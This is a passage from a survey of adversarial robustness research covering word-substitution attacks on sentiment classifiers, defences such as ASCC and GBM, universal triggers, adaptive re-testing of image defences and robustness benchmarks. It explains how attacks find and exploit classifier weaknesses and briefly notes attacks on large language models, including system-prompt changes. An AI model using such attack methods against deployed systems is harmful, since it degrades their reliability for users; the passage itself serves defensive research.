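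Lists of substitutes like these take the place of a perturbation budget. If $S(w_i)$ is the list for the word $w_i$, Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, write the set of texts open to the attacker as

$$S_{\text{adv}}(x) = \{\langle w'_1, \dots, w'_N\rangle \;:\; w'_i \in S(w_i) \cup \{w_i\}\}$$

Many tests also cap the number of words that may change. In *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) put the average number of possible versions per review at $6^{108}$, or about $10^{84}$, for the film reviews in IMDB, the standard collection for this task. Nobody can check them all, so an attack has to search among them.

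### An attack that follows the boundary

In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Meng and Wattenhofer (2020) use the vector space only as a guide, so every replacement is a real word. In their networks, an encoder turns the whole review into one vector $v$, and a final layer classifies it.

The attack first looks for the word that matters most. It replaces each word in turn with a meaningless token and picks the one whose removal lowers the probability of the correct class furthest. WordNet, a dictionary database, supplies the synonyms. DeepFool then finds the boundary point $b$ nearest to the review's vector. For each synonym $m$, the attack computes the review's new vector $v_m$ and measures how far the replacement moves it towards $b$:

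$$z_m = (v_m - v)\cdot\frac{b-v}{\lVert b-v\rVert}$$

Suppose one synonym moves the vector by 1 unit, but only 0.2 of that is towards the boundary, and another moves it by 0.5 units, of which 0.4 is towards the boundary. The attack uses the second synonym, then repeats the process with the next most important word until the prediction changes or no words are left.

In one negative review of a dinosaur film, the attack changed "boredom" to "ennui", "save" to "preserve" and "unfortunately" to "regrettably". The distance to the boundary fell from 0.80 to 0.56, then to 0.25 and finally to −0.14, on the wrong side, while the probability of "negative" fell from 84.2% to 42.9%. At each stage, the logarithm of the odds is about 2.1 times the distance, as it would be with a flat boundary. In another review, replacing "tedious" with "wordy" was enough to change the classification.

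Meng and Wattenhofer attacked every IMDB test review that their networks had classified correctly, allowing up to 50 replacements per review. They succeeded on 96.1% of reviews against a convolutional network and 99.1% against a recurrent network, which reads the words in order. They changed about 3% of the words, or eight in a review of average length. PWWS, an earlier attack that chooses synonyms by their effect on the probability of the correct class, succeeded on 89.0% and 84.1% of a sample of reviews, respectively, and changed slightly more words.

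These attacks reveal faults only if the changes preserve the review's sentiment. Meng and Wattenhofer showed 100 altered reviews and the 100 originals to paid workers, with five people judging each text. The majority gave the correct label for 90% of the altered reviews and 92% of the originals, so the changes had mostly preserved the sentiment. However, the workers thought the altered reviews were more likely to have been changed by a machine, rating that likelihood 3.14 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.59 for the originals, on a scale that started at 1.

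Alzantot and colleagues' attack uses the network's probabilities but not its gradients. It keeps 60 altered versions of a review and favours those closest to fooling the network. It combines pairs by taking each word from one or the other, replaces another word in each result, and repeats this for up to 20 generations. On IMDB, this genetic attack succeeded on 97% of reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average. A greedy attack that made the same kind of replacement without a population succeeded on only 52%. When 20 volunteers judged the sentiment of altered reviews, 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment.

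### Faults specific to one network

A successful attack does not show whether the weakness is specific to one network or comes from a pattern that all networks learn from the data. *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers* (Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay, 2024) provides some evidence on this, although the study addressed a different question. The researchers trained ten recurrent networks on IMDB reviews, using word vectors with 100 to 1,100 dimensions. They attacked each network with a method based on TextFooler, which replaces the most important words first, and tested the altered reviews on all ten.

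The networks classified 91% to 95% of unaltered reviews correctly. Their accuracy fell to between 22% and 33% on reviews altered to fool the same network, but only to between 68% and 86% on reviews altered to fool one of the others. The gap was much smaller on short Twitter messages, where accuracy was 56% to 67% on messages altered to fool the same network and 65% to 75% on messages altered to fool another.

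Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that an attack works well only on networks with the same number of dimensions. A simpler explanation may be that the networks were trained separately. Reviews altered to fool the network with 900 dimensions left an accuracy of 75% at 950 dimensions, 82% at 1,000 and 81% at 100. If the number of dimensions were the cause, a small mismatch should have protected a network much less than a large one. Trying the same reviews on a second, separately trained network with 900 dimensions would have tested this. By the reasoning that Crawford and colleagues apply to images, most of these errors look like bugs rather than fragile features.

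The proposed defence, a vote among five of the networks, scored 68% to 83% under the same attacks. But each attack targeted a single network, whereas a real attacker would search for words that change the vote.

Detection would also leave the decision boundary unchanged. Mahdavi, Keivandarian and Carvalho (2023), in *Adaptive Attack Detection in Text Classification*, propose a detector that uses "space exploration features" taken from BERT, a language model that researchers often train further as a classifier. An extra training term would push the average feature vectors of the classes apart, and the detector would flag any text in a sparsely populated region. The paper reports no experiment, and the planned evaluation uses malware datasets. The extra term also does not penalise the spread within a class, so a network could satisfy it simply by enlarging all its features.

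### Contrast sets

Synonym attacks test whether a classifier changes its answer when the sentiment stays the same. A classifier can also fail by keeping its answer when the sentiment has changed. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova et al., 2020) tests for this with small edits made by hand.

They start from the correct boundary, which a network ought to match. Around a text $x$, they define the local decision boundary as all nearby texts together with their correct labels:

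$$\{(x', y') \;:\; d(x, x') < \varepsilon\}$$

Texts are discrete points, so the decision boundary is a division of them into classes, not a surface. No formula for the distance $d$ captures what people mean by a small edit, so Gardner and colleagues had experts judge which edits were small. A contrast set is a sample of the texts that experts judge to be close to $x$, usually ones with a different label from $x$.

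For IMDB, editors changed 488 test reviews so that the sentiment reversed. One negative review called a film's premise "promising" and its gags "copious" but said the film failed to connect with its audience. In the edited version, the premise is "perfect", the gags are "hilarious" and the film connects deeply with its audience. The editors did not see a classifier's answers while they worked, so that the set would not concentrate on errors peculiar to one network.

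BERT classified 93.8% of the original reviews correctly but only 84.2% of the edited ones. It classified both reviews correctly in 77.8% of pairs. People scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited reviews, so the edited reviews were not simply harder.

BERT almost never got both reviews in a pair wrong, since its error rates on the two groups, 6.2% and 15.8%, add up to almost exactly the 22.2% of pairs that contain an error. In nearly every failed pair, it therefore gave both reviews the same label, which means that the edit reversed the sentiment without crossing the network's decision boundary.

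Gardner and colleagues stress that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. They can prove that the boundary is wrong near a review but not that it is right, because the editors tried only one of many possible changes.

Training a network to ignore word changes could make this second kind of failure worse. Dong and colleagues tried an extreme version, in which the network treats all words linked by a chain of substitutes as the same word. No such substitution can then change its prediction, so its accuracy is the same on clean and attacked text. But that accuracy was only 71.3%, because the chains also link words with quite different meanings.

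### Training on blends of substitutes

Dong and colleagues' main method, adversarial sparse convex combination (ASCC), keeps the words distinct. It uses gradients to search for the worst substitutions, but only in the space between a word's own substitutes.

A word counts as one of its own substitutes. Suppose the substitutes for "terrible" are "terrible" at (0, 0), "awful" at (2, 0) and "horrific" at (0, 2), using vectors of only two numbers for simplicity. The convex hull of these points is the triangle between them, which has an area of 2. Earlier methods searched in boxes or balls. The smallest box around the three words has an area of 4 and includes the point (2, 2), which is outside the triangle. A circle around "terrible" that reaches the other two words has an area of about 12.6. In hundreds of dimensions the excess is far greater, and training against all of it forces the network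 to resist changes that no attacker could make.

Every point in the triangle is a weighted average of its corners, just as a blended image is an average of two photographs:

$$\hat v = \sum_j w_j v_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{a_j}}{\sum_k e^{a_k}}$$

The second formula turns any numbers $a_j$ into positive weights that sum to one, so the attack can adjust the $a_j$ by gradient steps without leaving the triangle. If all three $a_j$ are zero, each word has a weight of one third and the point is (0.67, 0.67). If moving towards "horrific" raises the loss, the attack might reach $a = (0, 0, 3)$. The weights are then about 0.05, 0.05 and 0.91, and the point is (0.09, 1.82), close to "horrific".

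Left to itself, the search may settle on a blend that corresponds to no word. ASCC therefore charges the attack for the entropy of the weights,

$$H(w) = -\sum_j w_j \log w_j$$

which is zero for a single word, 0.37 for the weights near "horrific" and 1.10 for the even blend. The attack maximises

$$\beta\, KL\big(p(v)\,\Vert\,p(\hat v)\big) - \alpha\,\bar H$$

where $\bar H$ is the average entropy over all the words in the review, α is 10 and β is 4. If every word were an even blend like the one above, the penalty would be 11.0. If every word were as close to a real substitute as the point near "horrific", it would be 3.7. The attack chooses the blends only if they change the network's prediction by enough to make up the difference.

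The attack takes ten steps for every review in a batch. The network then trains on the ordinary loss for the clean review plus the same $KL$ term, so its objective has the same form as the TRADES objective. Training also changes the word vectors, moving each substitute's vector in proportion to the substitute's weight in the attack.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 IMDB reviews. Each cell in the table gives accuracy for a recurrent network, then a convolutional one. "First-order" training uses the gradient to guess the worst replacement for each word.

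| Training | Clean | Genetic attack | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.5% / 87.2% | 1.0% / 7.0% | 0.2% / 11.3% |
| L2 ball | 84.6% / 84.5% | 20.1% / 36.7% | 11.7% / 46.2% |
| First-order | 83.2% / 80.3% | 72.5% / 51.2% | 66.7% / 74.1% |
| Box, with computed bounds | 76.8% / 81.0% | 64.7% / 75.0% | 59.6% / 69.5% |
| ASCC | 82.5% / 81.7% | 79.0% / 78.2% | 77.1% / 76.2% |

With ASCC, the attacks lowered the networks' accuracy by less than six points. PGD lowered the accuracy of Wang and colleagues' adversarially trained image network by 31 points. The comparison favors the text networks, however, because the attacker could use only substitutes from set lists, and the training had used the same lists.

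Removing the penalty for blends lowered the convolutional network's accuracy from 78.2% to 75.1% under the genetic attack and from 75.7% to 61.6% under PWWS. A stronger penalty (α = 15) raised accuracy under PWWS to 78.3% but lowered it under the genetic attack to 76.1%, perhaps because the search became too narrow to find the worst cases.

Much of the repair was in the word vectors. Dong and colleagues froze the vectors from a network trained with ASCC and trained a new recurrent network on them in the ordinary way. It scored 73.4% under the genetic attack, compared with 7.9% for the same network with GloVe vectors. This resembles Siddiqui and Breuel's finding that retraining the early layers, but not the late ones, makes an image network robust.

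### Why 1,000 adversarial reviews did not help

Alzantot and colleagues had tried a much simpler repair in 2018. They attacked an ordinary network to make 1,000 adversarial reviews from the training set, added these to the training data and trained a new network from scratch. The new network classified almost all of the added reviews correctly, but it was no more robust than the old one to attacks on test reviews. They took this as a sign of how varied their attack's changes were.

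The number of possible versions of each review is part of the explanation. The added reviews made up 4% of the training set, and each was one of perhaps $10^{84}$ possible versions. A network can learn each one as a special case. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues saw something similar with images, where training on 100 adversarial photographs moved the boundary mainly around those photographs.

Dong and colleagues also trained a network on randomly chosen substitutions, and its accuracy under the genetic attack was 46 points lower than with ASCC. Random substitutions almost never produce the rare combinations that fool a network, so training has to search for those combinations rather than just add more examples.

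Training also needs new adversarial examples as the network changes. Alzantot and colleagues attacked only the original network, and the retrained network had a different boundary with its own weak points. A successful attack took 43.5 seconds on average, so repeating the attack on all 25,000 training reviews would have added about 300 hours to each pass through the data. ASCC's gradient search attacks every review in every pass, and the whole training took about two hours.

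Meng and Wattenhofer's retraining experiment falls between these two. They started with trained networks and, in every pass, generated new adversarial reviews and added those that fooled the current network to the training set. The attack's success rate gradually fell. The number of words it had to replace rose at first and later declined, which they attribute to the networks learning to resist the most heavily altered reviews first. Clean accuracy fell on IMDB as training continued, but not on a set of news articles. Fresh examples evidently helped, but Meng and Wattenhofer tested only against the attack used in training.

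The size of the changes also matters. In the table above, training within an L2 ball gave little protection, even though it used fresh worst-case changes for every review. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MPAT*, explain that a small ball around a word's vector covers only slight shifts, whereas an attacker substitutes a different word. A larger ball would include vectors that have lost the word's meaning. Their method first paraphrases a review and swaps in random synonyms, then adds a small worst-case shift to the vectors. They report better protection than earlier methods without a loss of ordinary accuracy. However, because the method chooses words at random, it may miss some of the combinations that ASCC looks for.

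No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. The studies also used different networks and text lengths. Alzantot and colleagues cut their reviews to 100 words, and Dong and colleagues cut theirs to 300.

### Later tests of ASCC and its rivals

Bouri and Saoud retested ASCC in 2025 on 1,000 IMDB reviews, using three attacks that take substitute words from several sources. One, PWWS, uses WordNet, and another, PSO, uses HowNet, a database that breaks words down into units of meaning. Ordinary networks scored below 3% under all three attacks. With ASCC, the convolutional network scored between 74.0% and 75.5% and the recurrent one between 74.2% and 76.8%, so the repair does not depend on one attack or one list of synonyms.

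In Bouri and Saoud's comparison, ASCC helped BERT much less than it helped small networks. BERT with ASCC scored 87.8% on clean reviews but only 19.4% under TextFooler, compared with 10.3% without any defence. Dong and colleagues had reported a much larger gain under the genetic attack, where ASCC raised BERT's accuracy from 16.4% to 70.2%, while its clean accuracy fell from 92.2% to 77.5%. The two tests used different attacks, and the higher clean accuracy in Bouri and Saoud's test suggests that the training differed too, perhaps with less weight on robustness.

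Bouri and Saoud's own method, GBM, penalises a network during training if small changes in its inputs could cause large changes in its outputs. It matched or beat ASCC under every attack without lowering clean accuracy. With GBM, BERT's accuracy was 92.1% on clean reviews and 90.6% under TextFooler.

GBM's loss of only 1.5 points under TextFooler calls for caution, because the same attack nearly destroys the undefended network's accuracy. TextFooler uses changes in the network's confidence to choose words, and GBM may have made that signal less useful without removing the weak points, as defensive distillation did to the signal PGD uses. It is also unclear why GBM works so well here, since it limits the sensitivity of the layers that follow BERT but not of BERT's own twelve layers. On S4, a newer design for processing sequences, the same method reached only 52.6% under TextFooler. An attack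 designed specifically against GBM would be a better test.

### Retraining on fresh triggers

Synonym attacks tailor their changes to each review, but a universal trigger is a short phrase that fools the classifier when an attacker puts it in front of almost any text. Eric Wallace and others published a gradient search for triggers in 2019, which tends to produce gibberish such as "zoning tapping fiennes". *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) adds filters for grammar and fluency to this search to get phrases that sound natural.

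On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews, an ordinary network classified 91.0% of positive sentences correctly. The best triggers, such as "irredeemably disgusting garbage", reduced this to as low as 4%, and even the crude trigger "bad bad bad" reduced it to 37.8%. But a person who read such words in front of a compliment might also doubt that the review was positive, and Arockiaraj and colleagues do not report asking anyone. The gibberish triggers are better evidence of a fault because they express no opinion.

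Each repair round attacks the current network to find new triggers, puts them in front of randomly chosen training sentences and trains the network again. Arockiaraj and colleagues ran 100 rounds, using triggers that make the network classify negative reviews as positive.

| Training | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.5% | 3.0% |
| Original data plus triggers on 60% of sentences | 78.7% | 32.9% |
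| Original data plus triggers on all sentences | 78.0% | 32.9% |
| Sentences with triggers only | 83.9% | 48.8% |

(The abstract gives 12% as the starting point. That is the ordinary network's accuracy with the natural-sounding triggers in a separate experiment.)

After twenty rounds, accuracy had risen to between 11% and 23%, so the network kept improving as the triggers accumulated. Fresh attacks had a clear effect, unlike the 1,000 fixed reviews. But a new trigger could still fool the best network on half of the negative sentences. A trigger can use any word in the vocabulary, which allows far more attacks than a list of synonyms does, and each round protects against only the few that the search has just found.

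The gain in clean accuracy is doubtful. Arockiaraj and colleagues tested each attack only on sentences of the class it was meant to flip, and the percentages in the table are all consistent with testing on the 428 negative sentences in the development set. A network that had only become more likely to answer "negative" would improve in both columns. They would also need to report its accuracy on positive sentences to rule this out.

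### Large language models

Large language models can classify a review's sentiment on request, without any special training. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) notes that adversarial changes also affect these models when people use them as classifiers. The recent tests, however, concern classification in general more than sentiment.

*From Insight to Exploit* (2025) describes attacks in which a language model writes the adversarial texts. The paper tests them on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B in four sensitive classification tasks and reports that texts written to fool one model often fool others. If so, these errors differ from those of the recurrent networks that Chattopadhyay and colleagues studied, where attacks lost most of their effect on a different network. Attacks written by language models should also become stronger as those models improve.

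*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) examines models that state how sure they are of an answer. The attacks aim to lower this stated confidence, but they often also change 50% to 100% of the answers. Changing the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) lowered confidence most, while changing the worked examples in the prompt altered more of the answers. A sentiment classifier built by prompting such a model therefore has weak points outside the review text, which training on altered reviews would not repair.

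GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B both date from 2024, and later models may resist these attacks better. A useful sentiment test would give current models both the contrast sets and the altered IMDB reviews that people still label correctly, to measure both kinds of failure on the same task.

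## Re-testing repaired networks with stronger attacks

Resisting the attack used in training is only weak evidence that a network is robust. Training may have moved the decision boundary away from the data, or may only have made the boundary harder for that attack to find, and the measured accuracy would look the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires attacking the finished network by other means, preferably with an adaptive attack, which exploits knowledge of the defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, because an attacker needs only one that does.

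### How a network can hide its gradients

PGD follows the gradient of the loss. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write this gradient in terms of the scores $f_k$ and the probabilities $p_k$:

$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x f_y + \sum_{k \neq y} p_k\, \nabla_x f_k$$

When the network is almost certain of the correct class $y$, every term is close to zero. If there are two classes and the correct one leads by 2, the wrong class has a probability of 0.12, and the gradient is useful. Multiplying all the scores by 100 does not move the boundary, but it raises the lead to 200 and reduces the probability to about $10^{-87}$, which is too small for the 32-bit numbers that networks normally use. The computer stores it as zero, so the gradient vanishes and PGD makes no progress.

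Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy fell only from 81.3% to 79.7% under an improved version of PGD, but to 40.2% under a set of four different attacks. Dividing the network's scores by a constant before the attack made ordinary PGD far more effective.

Other defences hide gradients by design. Some include a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding. Athalye and colleagues attack these by running the defence as usual but computing the gradient as if a smooth approximation had replaced that step. If a defence changes the input at random, they average the gradient over many random draws. If a long chain of repeated computations makes the gradient vanish or explode, they rewrite the problem in other variables so that the gradient doesn't pass through the chain.

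The k-winners-take-all defence shows how badly hidden gradients can mislead a robustness test. It keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input alters which values survive, so the scores jump, and the gradient at a single point doesn't reflect those jumps. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random shifts of the image. Their attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network with this defence from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone gives the same architecture more than 40%, so adding k-winners-take-all undid the repair. The attack used during training probably also failed to find real adversarial examples, so the network never learned from them.

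### Warning signs

Some test results are a sign that the attack isn't working. An attack with many small steps should do at least as well as one with a single step, and an attacker who can see inside the network should do at least as well as one who can't. Random guessing within the perturbation budget shouldn't find errors that a gradient attack misses. The attack should succeed more often with a larger budget and every time with an unlimited one, since the attacker could then replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. Athalye and colleagues list violations of these five rules as typical signs of hidden gradients. Tramèr and colleagues add that an adaptive attack should nearly always do much better than one that ignores the defence.

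A defence can show none of these five signs and still be weak. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers have come to treat the signs as a sufficient test, although the signs don't cover every case.

An ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18 in *RegMix* (Liu and Ojha, 2025) shows what a sound result looks like. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 53.4% under ten steps of PGD, 52.5% under twenty, 52.3% under fifty and 48.9% under AutoAttack. The extra PGD steps barely lowered accuracy, and AutoAttack, which uses a more varied set of attacks, lowered it by a few more points.

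### Three rounds of re-testing

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers claimed that all nine resisted attackers with full access to the network, but offered no proof. Seven defences relied on hidden gradients. Attacks within the designers' chosen perturbation limits reduced six of these to between 0% and 9% accuracy, while the seventh, for handwritten digits, kept 55% accuracy. The other two used adversarial training. The version by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy, and a variant kept 15% under a perturbation limit about half as large.

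By 2020, designers tested nearly all new defences against adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences presented at leading conferences and got past all of them. The designers had often tested with an attack built to beat an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own.

Mixup Inference is a case of this, and it bears on the mixing methods described earlier. It blends each input with 15 other images, using 60% of the input each time, and averages the network's scores for the blends. Its designers ran a separate attack on several blends and averaged the finished changes. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradients at every step of a single attack. Accuracy fell from about 57% to 43.9%, while the underlying network had 42.5% without the defence. (That network came from interpolated adversarial training, so the 42.5% is also a useful check on that method.)

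Tramèr and colleagues also defeated a detector that looked for inputs whose scores changed abnormally under random noise. This check easily catches standard attacks because they produce examples unusually close to the boundary or unusually far past it. The detector's designers reported that it caught 71.4% of adversarial examples. It caught none after Tramèr and colleagues made each altered image's scores resemble those of an ordinary image from another class, including under noise. This confirms the doubt about Yousefzadeh's rule that inputs very close to a boundary are probably adversarial.

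Such attacks take expert work for each defence. Croce and Hein wanted a test that anyone could run without tuning, and AutoAttack was the result. Two of its four attacks are versions of PGD that start with large steps and halve them when progress stalls. One uses the ordinary loss. The other uses a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores:

$$-\frac{f_y - \max_{k\neq y} f_k}{f_{(1)} - f_{(3)}}$$

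Here $f_{(1)}$ and $f_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 5 and the next two score 3 and 1, the loss is −2/4, or −0.5, and multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change it. Of the other two attacks, FAB searches for the smallest change that crosses the boundary, and Square Attack makes random changes without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The variety matters because different attacks can give very different results. One CIFAR-10 network kept 89.5% accuracy under PGD with the ordinary loss but 0% under PGD with the scale-free loss.

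Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the published figure, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. For the other network, the two figures differed by 0.03 points. In nine further tests of randomised defences, robust accuracy was always lower than reported, by more than 10 points in seven cases.

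The table lists two results from Tramèr and colleagues, followed by three from Croce and Hein. All five are for CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of about 8/255.

| Defence | Reported | Re-tested |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Mixup Inference | about 57% | 43.9% |
| MMA | 47.18% | 41.44% |
| TRADES | 56.43% | 53.08% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04% | 44.04% |

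The methods that train directly on worst-case changes lost between three and six points, which was still enough to change their ranking. MMA, which matches the size of each attack to the image's distance from the decision boundary, had looked level with standard adversarial training but ended up 2.6 points behind it.

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum, and Tramèr and colleagues insist that nobody can automate a truly adaptive attack.

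### GAIRAT

GAIRAT is one of the methods that give more weight to training images near the boundary. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that even large networks lack the capacity to fit every adversarial example, so training should concentrate on the images that matter most for the boundary's position. It measures an image's distance by κ, the number of PGD steps the image withstands before the network misclassifies it. If the attack takes at most $K$ steps, the image's weight in the loss is

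$$\omega = \frac{1 + \tanh\big(\lambda + 5(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

The constant λ controls how sharply the weights differ between images. With $K = 10$ and λ = 0, an image that withstands three steps has a weight of 0.98 and one that withstands seven has a weight of 0.018. An image that withstands all ten has a weight of 0.00005, so it has almost no effect on training. Images that the network already gets wrong receive the largest weight. The method then rescales the weights to average one and applies them only after a period of ordinary adversarial training, because distances mean little before the network has learned anything.

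In the first tests on CIFAR-10, a wide residual network had 53.76% accuracy under twenty steps of PGD at the end of training, compared with 46.73% for standard adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was only about a point lower. Under a longer attack with five random starts, the lead was smaller, at 50.32% against 46.08%.

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, retrained GAIRAT with the published code and changed the attack only by multiplying the network's scores by ten before computing the loss. Accuracy fell to 43.89% under twenty steps and 43.27% under the longer attack. The same multiplication weakened the attack on standard adversarial training, so the lowest accuracy for that method remained 46.08%. This put GAIRAT, which had previously held a clear lead, almost three points behind.

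Hitaj and colleagues explain that the weights bias the network towards some images and subtly mask the gradient, and that the multiplication undoes this masking. Running PGD for longer didn't expose the problem, as even 200 very small steps barely lowered the accuracy. Their explanation of why multiplying helps is incomplete, though, because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. A small gradient therefore doesn't weaken the attack unless it is exactly zero, and in the earlier example larger scores made zeros more likely.

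The multiplication may work by directing the attack toward the nearest rival class. The gradient formula weights each rival class by its probability. Suppose "dog" scores 0.2 below "cat" and eight other classes score 0.5 below "cat". "Dog" then has only 14% of the rivals' combined probability, so the attack moves the image toward all nine rivals at once. Multiplying the scores by ten raises its share to 72%, so the attack moves the image mainly toward "dog". This would explain the result if GAIRAT leaves the scores close together, which Hitaj and colleagues did not measure.

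The GAIRAT paper itself now concedes that training against PGD protects well against PGD but not equally well against every other attack.

### Robust overfitting

The point at which training stops can also make a comparison misleading. In ordinary training, researchers usually continue for as long as they can, since accuracy on test images tends to keep improving or at least hold steady. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, however, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that adversarial training leads to what they call robust overfitting. After a certain point, the network keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training images but gets worse at resisting attacks on test images.

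On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under ten steps of PGD peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates), and fell to 48.6% by the end of training. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, it fell from 37.3% to about 14.5%, though it varied widely over the last few epochs. Robust accuracy also peaked and then fell on house-number images, on CIFAR-100 and under L2 attacks.

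Rice and colleagues tried weight penalties, mixup and several other remedies, and none clearly beat early stopping. Extra unlabelled data helped at some points in training, but the results fluctuated a lot.

Early stopping also accounted for much of the progress that newer methods seemed to have made. Standard adversarial training, stopped at its best point, matched the 56.6% that the designers of TRADES had reported under the same kind of attack. When Rice and colleagues let TRADES run to the end, it fell to 49.4%. (They chose the best stopping point by looking at the test images, as the TRADES result also had, so both peaks are slightly flattering.)

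In GAIRAT's own results, standard adversarial training scored 46.73% at the end of training but 51.96% at its best checkpoint, a gain of 5.2 points from early stopping without any reweighting. GAIRAT's best checkpoint scored 57.81%, so early stopping doesn't explain its whole lead under PGD. The rest of that lead has to be interpreted alongside the re-test by Hitaj and colleagues.

### The best networks now

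RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, tests every network with AutoAttack and also accepts results from outside researchers who design adaptive attacks. One CIFAR-10 network in the ranking shows why these adaptive attacks are necessary. It consists of an older network plus MeanSparse, an operation inserted after training that suppresses small deviations of the features from their average, and it has 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. An attack that replaced MeanSparse with a smooth approximation when computing gradients lowered its robust accuracy to 73.10%, below the older network's 73.71% without MeanSparse.

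RobustBench shows the same reversal on CIFAR-100, where MeanSparse appeared to raise robust accuracy from 42.67% to 44.78%, but accuracy under the better attack was 42.25%.

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 that has held up is therefore 73.71%, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%. The network, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, is a WideResNet with 94 layers and 16 times the standard width. Its training used 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times as many as CIFAR-10's own training set contains, and adversarial training at this scale takes a great deal of compute.

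On ImageNet, *VanillaBench* reports 62.12% robust and 78.80% clean accuracy for Swin-L, a large transformer network, with MeanSparse added. The best ImageNet network in Croce and Hein's 2020 tests had 27.6% accuracy under perturbations of up to 4/255, the usual limit for this dataset. MeanSparse inflated both CIFAR results by more than two points, so the 62.12% may also be somewhat too high.

Robust networks are still less accurate on ordinary images. In the *VanillaBench* comparison for CIFAR-10, their clean accuracy was 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points lower than that of ordinary networks with the same architecture.

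### Where the gains come from

Comparing networks of the same or similar design gives a rough idea of what each ingredient contributes. The table shows CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack. The two networks without extra data are from Liu and Ojha and from Wang and colleagues. The next three come from a copy of the RobustBench table in *Initial Query*, and the last is the current leader.

| Network | Extra training images | Clean | AutoAttack |
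|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | none | 82.65% | 48.93% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | none | 87.49% | 50.96% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 100 million synthetic | 87.35% | 58.63% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| WideResNet-28-10 with GAIRAT | unlabelled photographs | 89.36% | 59.64% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Extra images add roughly nine or ten points for both the small and the medium-sized network, while a larger network alone adds only about two. The top-scoring network, which is far larger and uses the most data, is another 14 points ahead, so size seems to help mainly when there is enough data. The training recipes also differ in other ways, so these comparisons don't isolate the effects of size and data.

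GAIRAT's weighting adds 0.11 points to the same architecture with extra data, and even that gain is doubtful because its entry uses a slightly smaller perturbation budget (0.031 instead of 8/255, or about 0.0314). Wang and colleagues' method, which is also built around boundary samples, gained 1.2 points on a ResNet-18, but part of that gain is probably unrelated to the boundary. Nearly all of the improvement since 2018 therefore comes from data, network size and general training technique, with boundary-specific ideas contributing about a point at most.

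More data won't make a network fully robust. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes earlier measurements showing that robustness on CIFAR-10 grew with the size of the network and the dataset but levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images also fool people.

### Other norms and other kinds of change

All these figures measure resistance to one kind of change, and that resistance may not carry over to others. Suppose a network withstands every L∞ change of up to 8/255, or 0.031. An attacker allowed an L2 change of 0.5 can change a single colour value by 0.5, which is 16 times the L∞ limit. Only L2 changes of up to 0.031 are certain to stay within that limit.

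Athalye and colleagues noted in 2018 that training on L∞ examples gives only limited protection under other norms. That protection is also hard to measure. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) describes an attack that searches for boundary points directly instead of maximizing the loss. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of the input space, so a solver can find the nearest boundary point in any one region. The attack checks several hundred regions, sampling new ones around the best point found so far. Its results showed that PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack had overestimated the L2 robustness of networks trained against L∞ changes, in some cases by a large margin.

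*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) counts adversarial training among the few defences that withstand adaptive attacks, but still lists its failure to transfer across kinds of attack as a major limitation.

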